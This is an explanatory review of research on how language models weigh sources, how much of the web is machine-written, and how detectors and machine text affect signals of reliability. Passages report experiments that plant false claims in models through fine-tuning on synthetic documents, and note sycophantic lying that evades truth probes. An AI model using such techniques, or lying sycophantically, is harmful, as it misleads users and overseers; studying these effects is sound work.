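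It mattered more whether the documents were consistent with each other and how directly they stated the claim. Making a set of poor drafts more consistent and direct helped a lot, while making them look more realistic helped much less, even though some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. More variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Agreement among many different kinds of document therefore influenced the model's reasoning more than repetition of one text in slightly different words.

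These results do not contradict the formality experiment, because the conditions were different. Li and colleagues compared two equally common versions. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, all the new documents about a claim agreed, and the only opposing evidence came from pretraining. Style may matter when the evidence is evenly balanced but matter very little when thousands of documents agree.

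When a model reads false text in its prompt, a formal style is more misleading than other styles on some questions but not on others. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) compared six styles of misinformation. Text resembling a Wikipedia entry or scientific reference misled models more on questions that needed one step of reasoning, while news reports and confidently worded text misled them more on questions that needed several steps.

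### Groups of truthful authors

Style could also help a model connect facts on unrelated subjects. A medical agency may be reliable about vaccines and an encyclopedia about geography, but neither covers everything. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models link such authors through shared features such as formal writing or agreement on certain facts. They call this cluster a persona. If a passage has the features of the truthful persona, the model would predict that truthful statements follow, even on a subject it has not seen that author write about.

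The researchers first looked for signs of this in Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, and trained probes on its internal activity from before it began to answer. From the question alone, the probes predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which was better than guessing but far from reliable. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100%.)

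They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. According to human judges, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers reduced it to 6.7%. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model could not have learned their answers from the training questions. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets did not increase the share of truthful answers.

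Part of the gain may instead come from the model learning to reject false premises. Many TruthfulQA questions contain one, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning had a clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7%.

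#### An arithmetic experiment

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a group of truthful authors is necessary by training small models from scratch on equations by imaginary authors. The equations used invented operators, each with a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition, applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5, but authors who misunderstood it would subtract and get 1. Every equation began with a token that identified its author.

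In one version of the training data, two authors, A and B, usually used the true meanings of all four operators, and a third, C, usually used the false ones, so A and B formed a truthful group. In the other version, there was no such group because each author was right about only two of the operators, with little overlap.

Both versions also contained four more authors, D to G, whose equations covered only the first three operators. Author D was truthful on none of the three and author G on all of them. The researchers then asked the model to complete equations by these authors that used the fourth operator.

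When the training data included a truthful group, the model predicted that G would use the fourth operator correctly and D would use it incorrectly. Without a truthful group, its predictions followed no clear pattern. It even predicted that G would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. Both training sets contained correct equations for all four operators, but the model connected them only when the data included a truthful group.

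When the model completed an equation by the untruthful author D, a probe could still recover the true answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for an unrelated control answer. Probes could also recover the false answer. The model appeared to compute both answers and select one based on the author.

The experiment supports the hypothesis's claim about groups but does not test its claim about style. A token named each author, so the model had something close to a source label. Joshi and colleagues note that a real model would have to infer the author from the text. They add that real truthful authors do not agree about everything, and that true answers might be easier or harder to compute than false ones.

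#### Recognising falsehood without style

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed both authors and style from the training data. Each example contained two facts, such as the capital of one country followed by the capital of another. Both facts were correct in a share ρ of the examples, and random answers replaced both in the rest. An error in the first fact therefore meant that the second answer was random too.

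If there are very many possible answers, a model that uses this warning reduces its average penalty on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

The saving is greatest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only about 0.08 bits, but a small model trained on such data still learned to separate true examples from false ones. It memorised the correct answers within 1,000 batches, and at first it predicted them even after an error. After about 7,500 batches, the separation began to appear in its internal activity, and it became less confident in the correct answer after an error. Its only clue that an example was false was a conflict between the first fact and what it had already memorised.

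This helps with real text only if errors cluster on the same pages. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles with labels for the events they mention. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that errors cluster, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would also count as "false".

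Researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to complete statements about the languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable when two false sentences came before the statement than when two true ones did. The model had apparently learned that one false statement makes another more likely.

It is still uncertain how general this sense of truth is. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth, including logical, empirical and ethical truth. The probes worked well across most of these kinds, as one would expect if models had a shared representation of truth. They failed on some forms of lying, including sycophantic lying, which means telling people what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and narrow representations of truth.

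### Errors that agree with one another

In all these explanations, the model relies on agreement, which is useful only if true statements agree with each other more than false ones do. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when false statements also agree. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one condition and coherent in the other, where a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

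Measuring the result is harder than it looks. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half the solutions in its training data are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer easily, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

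share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many forms the errors can take. The table also gives the conventional measure, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time.

| Model size | Random errors: share for the correct answer | Random errors: correct answer wins against one wrong answer | Coherent errors: share for the correct answer |
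|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model favored the correct answer by nine points. The conventional measure made this effect look about four times as large. Small models spread probability over answers they have never seen, so their low scores do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors still assigned only 64.1% of the probability to the correct answers.

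No model filtered out the coherent errors. The models scored slightly below 50% on these errors mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to receive a higher probability. Larger models did no better. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share for the correct answer was 54.5–56.8% with random errors and 49.3–50.7% with coherent ones.

Krestnikov also tested errors that looked varied but followed a pattern set by the last digit of one number in the problem. The share for the correct answer fell to 43.1–44.7% when models could learn the pattern, but stayed above 50% when it was too hard for them to learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer the pattern produced, so the models may have become less certain without coming to favour the false rule.

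Models did favour the truth over one coherent error, a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct answer scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov could not explain why. He also withdrew an earlier claim, still reflected in the paper's title, that models favour true answers because they are easier to compress. His control experiments did not support it.

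The model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors were much less harmful. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

The difference also appeared in ordinary text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing names, such as "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, the models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs. All these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

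#### Choosing the most probable answer

A model can correct random errors even if it has no preference for the truth. In the example with 12 wrong answers, a program that always picks the most probable answer would be right every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes this as a form of "wisdom of the crowd" that lets a model outperform the people whose work it learned from. The idea comes from *Transcendence* (2024), which tested it in a simple simulation with five error-prone experts. This kind of correction works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

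Krestnikov's models behaved as this account predicts. When the largest model in the table wrote out its most probable solution, it was right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% of the time after training with coherent errors. A shared misconception is a coherent error, and choosing the most probable answer does not protect against a misconception that is as common as the truth.

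### New text against earlier knowledge

Developers often update an existing model with fresh web text, so most commercial models have already learned a great deal before they are trained on a new false claim. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) simulated such updates on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The new text was about 52 well-known facts, in several styles from social media posts to academic prose. The researchers varied how much of it was false.

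When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the new text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was. Earlier knowledge therefore offered some protection when true and false text were equally common, but the correct answer still fell short of a majority because another 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. A model's preference could also stay stable for a long stretch of training and then flip abruptly.

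A false answer to a direct question does not always lead to a false decision. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on repeated false documents. The models then gave the false answer to 95.8–100% of direct questions. In a game where they had to use the same facts to choose a card, their rate of false choices was only 1.7–14.4 percentage points higher than that of models trained on matching true documents. Later training on true documents restored the correct answers, but not the decisions that depended on them.

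## How much web text is machine-written, and how well detectors can tell

Researchers chose how much false or machine-written text the models trained on in the experiments described so far, but nobody knows how much of the web is machine-written. Crawl records and page tags do not show whether a person or a model wrote the text, so researchers have to estimate the share with AI detectors, which classify a text by its wording alone. The main estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 9% to 50%. They differ mostly because the studies counted different things, and partly because the detectors make mistakes.

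### How detectors work

Most detectors either use a trained classifier or measure how predictable a text is. Open Pangram, a free classifier from Pangram Labs, is a small Llama model fine-tuned on texts labelled as human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated. It scores each text between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold at which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more human writing.

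Binoculars, another open detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to calculate the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its tokens are on average. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because models tend to choose probable words. Perplexity also depends on the subject, since any account of an obscure topic contains surprising words. Binoculars allows for this by dividing the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are under a related model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

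Human writing can also be predictable, especially if the model has memorised it. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to look for websites of mostly machine-written text, and wrongly flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. Unlike a watermark detector, neither type of detector has a key or record to check its guess against.

### Correcting the flagged share

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that is machine-written. Some flagged pages are the work of people, and some machine-written pages escape. If *p* is the true share, then

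flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the detector Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully machine-written texts in RAID, an English test collection. It also flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, giving it a specificity of 95.5%.

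With these rates, Open Pangram would flag 4.5% of pages on a web with no machine-written text, and 31.5% on a web where 40% of pages were machine-written. The flagged share is therefore too high when the true share is below about 14%, and too low when it is above that. It also understates growth, because a rise of 10 percentage points in the true share adds less than 7 points to the flagged share.

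The correction is reliable only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Researchers can measure specificity on old web pages, but to measure sensitivity they need pages known to be machine-written. Such pages are rarely labeled on the web, so researchers use test collections instead. Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any machine involvement ranged from 66% to 100% across the collections it had not trained on. If it flags 30% of a set of pages and has a specificity of 95.5%, the formula gives a prevalence of 41% with a sensitivity of 66%, and 27% with a sensitivity of 100%.

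### About a quarter of web pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from widely linked domains. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the researchers took pages from all of them. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

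The sample included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those that contained English. The researchers used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control group, assuming that almost every flag in them was a false alarm. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages, which supports this assumption. A statistical model estimated the share of AI-written pages and the detectors' error rates together, and weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in each crawl.

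The model's estimate of the machine-written share for August 2026 was about 24%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages, August 2026 | Machine-written |
|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
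| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Adjusting for language, domain type and page length hardly changed the difference between central and peripheral domains. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Most of that came from a rising machine-written share within those tiers, and little from growth in the number of peripheral pages.

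The estimate depends mainly on one detector, Open Pangram. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a detector that does no better than chance. In the model Visokay and colleagues fitted, this quantity was between −0.06 and 0.04 for the other detector, Binoculars, so Binoculars added little information. The narrow interval therefore relies heavily on the model's assumptions about Open Pangram, and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

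### Why other studies give different figures

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. Many pages in that crawl were older than ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022. Among pages published after that date, it flagged 35%.

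These two figures are consistent if roughly a quarter of all the pages date from after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10–15% of pages in each crawl had a publication date in their code, and these are not a random sample. News stories and blog posts are more likely to have a date than a page listing a shop's opening hours.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) dated each page by its earliest copy in the Internet Archive rather than by a printed date. They sampled English pages monthly from August 2022 to May 2025 and tested the longest paragraph on each page if it had at least 100 words. They found that about 35% of new websites were machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025, but found no significant link between this growth and factual errors. A page can be much older than its earliest archived copy, so some of the "new" pages may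 have been old.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, gives a higher figure for a narrower kind of page. Graphite collected 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share that was primarily machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The sample leaves out shop pages, home pages and forums, but includes the articles that companies publish to attract search traffic, which are cheap to produce with a language model.

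Even among articles, the share flagged as machine-written varies with the type of publisher. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or fully machine-written. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

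He and Govindan counted whole websites instead of pages and found that 20.9% of the sites in their Common Crawl sample from January to July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written text. Their method requires at least 15 pages of substantial English prose per site, and fewer than one in ten of the sites they first sampled had that many.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
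| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, with 500 or more characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
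| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% |
| He and Govindan | Whole websites with enough English prose | January–July 2026 | 21% |

#### The gap between 10% and 33%

It is harder to explain why Bestvater and colleagues reported a machine-written share of 10%, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for pages in English only. Both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages of all ages from Common Crawl, one month apart.

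Correcting the lower figure for detector errors would not close the gap. According to Pew Research Center, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate, and if the detector catches between 66% and 100% of machine-written pages, a flagged share of 10% means that 9–14% of pages are machine-written.

The minimum length of 500 characters of main text probably explains more. Only 58% of all pages in Visokay and colleagues' 71 snapshots met it. If the same proportion held for English pages, and all the shorter ones counted as human-written, the 32.8% figure would fall to about 19%.

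The teams also prepared the text differently. Bestvater and colleagues used the plain text from WET files, including menus, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. A machine-written article surrounded by human-written menus may get a lower detector score. The thresholds differed too. The Pew settings produced fewer false alarms on old pages, so they probably missed more machine-written text. It is unclear how much each choice contributed.

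#### A plateau in new articles

Graphite found a plateau in the machine-written share of new articles. If that share stays at half, the share among all articles keeps rising as new articles are added to older, human-written ones. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* nonetheless presented the plateau as a sign that machine-written text has not taken over the web.

Visokay and colleagues found that the overall machine-written share has been rising faster since early 2025. A constant machine-written share of new articles would not by itself cause this, so other kinds of page are probably contributing. Mostly machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do, according to He and Govindan, and Graphite's sample would not include product descriptions.

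#### Agreement between studies that share a detector

The agreement between the two 35% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies used detectors from Pangram Labs. The newspaper study, which Pangram staff co-wrote, did too, and one of Graphite's three detectors was Pangram's. Any errors these detectors share would affect all the results. Bestvater and colleagues found that Open Pangram agreed with a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, on 96% of pages. But most pages were human-written, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.61.

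He and Govindan's study is a more independent check because it used the Binoculars detector. It also found steep growth, from 2.0% of sites in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026.

None of these figures covers social media well, since many platforms block crawlers and most posts are too short to test. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 in *Machines in the Crowd?*. To avoid false alarms, they tested only comments of at least 250 tokens and flagged only those the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. The length rule alone removed about three quarters of the 38 million comments. They found little machine-written text overall, though its share briefly exceeded 8% in a community for teenagers. Because the settings were so strict, these results are weak evidence about ordinary short comments.

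### How often writers disclose it

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if authors and publishers said when a model had written their text, but they rarely do. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI (3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%). Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

False alarms cannot explain the missing disclosures. The same detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. At that rate, about 2 of the 200 flagged news articles would be human-written.

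The lack of disclosure is harder to judge when a person and a model both worked on the text. Of the flagged articles in the full sample, 43% appeared to mix human and machine writing. Some of the reporters who wrote them may have used a model only to polish their sentences, and newspapers disagree about whether readers need to know that. A detector can't show who supplied the facts or what the reporter checked.

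A byline can be present and still mislead readers about how the text was written. Russell and colleagues found one newspaper, the *Argonaut*, whose articles all appeared to be machine-written and carried the names of reporters they could find no information about. They also found an apparently human-written article containing a quotation that looked machine-written. The person quoted had probably used a model to prepare the statement, and the reporter may not have known.

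Politicians also seem to leave AI use undisclosed. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and on versions that a model had written from summaries of them. They applied it to recent written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish Riksdag, and found a steady rise in undisclosed machine-written text in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, recommends but does not require labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used.

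### Where detectors make mistakes

A detector's average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. The table shows how often the two detectors in the study by Visokay and colleagues flagged pages from before 2022. Nearly all these flags were false alarms. Every row except the last covers only English pages.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
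| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Most central domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central domains | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Short texts are hard to classify because they give a detector little evidence. On one dataset that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts with 256 tokens but 20% of those with 128. But more text does not always help. Open Pangram made most of its false alarms on the longest pages. These errors often occurred on the same domains, which suggests it was reacting to a site's template rather than the writing.

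#### Other languages

Detectors are much weaker outside English. Open Pangram caught 36.3% of the machine-written non-English texts in a multilingual collection, and Binoculars caught 15.1%. The commercial Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so they contained signs of machine writing that the open detectors missed. The collection is a poor guide to the current web because its machine-written texts came from 2023-era models, and more than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample were in languages that none of their test collections covered.

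This weakness makes the 17.0% estimate for non-English pages fragile. With a sensitivity of 36.3% and almost no false alarms, the estimate implies that Open Pangram flagged only about 6% of pages, and the rest comes from correcting for pages it missed. If it actually caught 70.8% of machine-written pages on the web, the same flagged share would mean a prevalence of about 9%, and the gap between English and other languages would be even larger.

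Russell and colleagues also found a language difference, but in the opposite direction. Their detector flagged 31.0% of the non-English articles in American newspapers, mostly Spanish ones, and 8.0% of the English articles. Local papers that publish in two languages may rely more on automatic tools. To test whether translation itself triggered the detector, they had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. On average, translation made the detector less likely to flag a text, so it probably does not explain the higher share, but it can hide machine writing.

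#### Mixed authorship

Two detectors can disagree about a text that a person and a model wrote together, even when both work as intended. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model's help. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half the documents in which the model had written more than three quarters of the tokens. Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which the model had written less than a quarter of the tokens.

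Whether model-edited text should count as machine-written depends on what the detector is for. He and Govindan deliberately treated a site as human-written if a model had only polished a person's text, while Bestvater and colleagues counted substantial editing as machine writing. A developer might keep a scientist's model-edited paper if the goal is to preserve human knowledge, but discard it if the goal is to preserve human style.

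Detectors may also mistake some people's writing for AI text more often than others'. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against second-language learners and neurodivergent writers.

### Using a detector to filter training data

A developer could run a detector on crawled pages and train only on the pages it doesn't flag. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, close to the overall share in August 2026, and the detector has a specificity of 98%. The table compares two assumed sensitivities.

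| Pages out of 1,000 | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, removed | 216 | 144 |
| Machine-written, kept | 24 | 96 |
| Human-written, removed | 15 | 15 |
| Human-written, kept | 745 | 745 |
| Machine-written share of the kept pages | 3.1% | 11.4% |

The better detector reduces the machine-written share from 24% to about 3% but wrongly discards 15 human-written pages. At a sensitivity of 60%, the share falls only to about 11%, and the same number of human-written pages are lost. The benefit could be smaller still for non-English pages. If 17% of them are machine-written and the detector catches 36.3% of those, the share falls only to about 11.5%, even with no false alarms.

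Stricter detector settings remove more machine-written text but also more human writing. On the RAID benchmark, lowering the share of human texts that Binoculars wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts it missed from 20% to 27%. When filtering a training set of billions of pages, wrongly flagging even 1% of human texts would remove a large number of them.

Filtering with Open Pangram would remove some kinds of human-written pages more often than others. With the settings that Visokay and colleagues used, it would remove more than a quarter of the human-written pages that combine English with another language. It would also remove 7.9% of human-written English pages from the most central domains but only 2.7% from the least central ones, even though central domains have the smallest share of machine-written text.

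The machine-written pages that pass the filter are those whose wording the detector scores as most human, perhaps because a person edited them or a newer model wrote them. A developer who checks the filtered data with the same detector would find almost no machine-written pages, since every page has already passed it.

This kind of filter also selects pages only by origin, so it can remove true pages and keep false ones. It does not recover the author, date or sources of the pages it keeps.

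Combining several pages from the same website makes filtering more accurate. He and Govindan tested their system on sites from 2014 and on copies of them in which a model had replaced the main text. With one page per site, in nine out of ten trials the system wrongly flagged at most 0.70% of the human-written sites and missed at most 15.2% of the machine-written ones. With 15 pages per site, these upper limits fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The web address is enough to group the pages. But small sites do not have enough pages, and open detectors often miss text from the newest models. He and Govindan found that a commercial detector could identify such sites, at more than 300 times the cost.

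## How machine-written text weakens the signals of reliability

A signal of reliability is useful only while it differs between reliable and unreliable pages. Language models make these differences easy to remove. They can rewrite a careless page in careful prose, or turn one answer into dozens of pages under invented authors' names. A model trained on these pages may then have less evidence about which claims are true.

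A search of preprints found no pretraining study that tests this directly. The case is an inference from controlled experiments, such as those with random tags and invented biographies, and from measurements of the web. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same facts and the same errors, with the errors in informal text for one model and in formal text for the other, and compare how often each model repeated the errors.

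### Writing style

Suppose half of all pages are reliable, and that 80% of the reliable pages and 30% of the unreliable ones have a formal style. The probability that a formal page is reliable is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

Now suppose that the people behind unreliable pages start using language models, until 75% of unreliable pages are formal. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 52%

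which is barely better than a coin toss. An informal style also becomes less of a warning, because the probability that an informal page is reliable rises from 22% to 44%. The mutual information between style and reliability falls from 0.191 bits per page to 0.003 bits. The web is no less accurate than before, since half the pages are still reliable, but style no longer helps to find them.

How much formal style weakens as a signal of reliability depends on who uses the models. In the example, a model has rewritten 22.5% of all pages, all of them unreliable. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the web is machine-written, so the example would fit today's web only if nearly all of that text came from unreliable sources. If models had instead rewritten a random 24% of pages and made them all formal, a formal page would have a 64% chance of being reliable. If careful writers used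 models more than careless ones, formal style could even become a better signal.

In the earlier experiments, a preference for newspapers over novels disappeared once other texts agreed with both equally often, and random tags had no effect when they carried no information. This suggests that a model trained on enough recent text would probably learn to give style little weight, so it would lose a clue to reliability but not be misled by it.

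A model trained mostly on older text could do worse, because it might learn the 73% figure and apply it to new pages, where the right figure is 52%. Publication dates would help it distinguish the two periods, but most training text does not include them.

### Agreement between pages

Suppose three pages give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, each page is right 80% of the time, and the two answers were equally likely at the start. If the pages are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three pages give odds of 64 to 1, or 98% confidence. If all three are rewordings of one model's answer, they count as a single page. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, and further rewordings would not raise them.

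A reader usually doesn't know which case applies. If *c* is the probability that the three pages share one origin, the confidence after seeing them agree is

(0.8*c* + 0.512(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.52(1 − *c*))

Here 0.512 is the chance that three independent pages are all correct, and 0.52 is the chance that they all agree. When *c* is 10%, the confidence is 95%, so even a small chance of copying roughly triples the risk of error, from about 1.5% to 4.8%. The confidence falls to 86% when *c* is 50%.

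Machine rewriting can hide the fact that two articles share an origin. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) examined news articles rewritten by GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. The rewritten articles were less similar to human-written ones on average, but their similarity scores varied less. They also left out source information. Software that looks for near-copies would be less likely to match such an article to its original, and readers would have less information for tracing it.

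Machine-written pages resemble one another more than human-written pages do. Dolezal and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between pairs of websites and found that the average was 33% higher for machine-written or machine-assisted sites (0.0701) than for the rest (0.0526). Average similarity was also higher in months when more of the sample was machine-written. Both figures are low because two random websites are usually about different things. The worked example relies on the assumption that the sites repeat the same errors, which this measure doesn't test.

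More direct evidence of dependence comes from simulations of chatbots that search for documents before answering. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that models' responses collapsed when the articles they retrieved were ones they had written. The study left models that retrieve another model's articles for future work. That case is closer to the real web, where the text comes from many models whose errors may overlap less.

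Pages that depend on each other can still be accurate. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the original pages. A larger model judged 67% of the new articles correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Combining sources probably removed some of their individual errors. But twenty such articles are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones, because they all draw on the same ten pages.

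### Names, links and citations

A byline is valuable because an author has a record and a reputation to lose. He and Govindan found a group of 18 mostly machine-written sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, whose advertising income all went to the same account. Each site credited every article to one fictitious author with a machine-generated portrait and a generic biography. The sites had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, more than 290,000 in all. A training set that kept bylines would list 18 prolific writers, with nothing in the bylines to connect them to one owner.

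A real name can also stay in use after the work that earned its reputation has stopped. The site employeebenefitscenter.net kept the same author name and topics after ChatGPT's release, but its later posts looked machine-written and were more formulaic, and their median length fell from 474 words to 373. He and Govindan's study compared pages from before and after the release on 34,172 sites. On 14% of the sites, the newer pages scored clearly closer to machine writing than the older ones. With the dates shuffled at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test.

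Domain names can change owners. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. About two thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A third of those older sites had previously looked unused or had been inactive for at least three years. If a model has learned to give more weight to text from a domain, the new owner's text gets that weight too. In the random-tag experiment, a false definition under a mostly reliable tag had more influence than a true one under an unreliable tag.

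Links are another signal that site owners can manufacture. He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical machine-written sites with no advertisements. All of them linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings. A developer who ranked domains by incoming links would count their links as 32 separate recommendations.

Chatbots can also give machine-written pages authority by citing them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran a detector on the pages they cited. The detector flagged about 16% of the pages as machine-written, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that machine-written pages are not necessarily poor, and they did not measure how many contained errors. But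 a person who sees a page cited in an answer may cite it elsewhere, which gives the page a human reference too.

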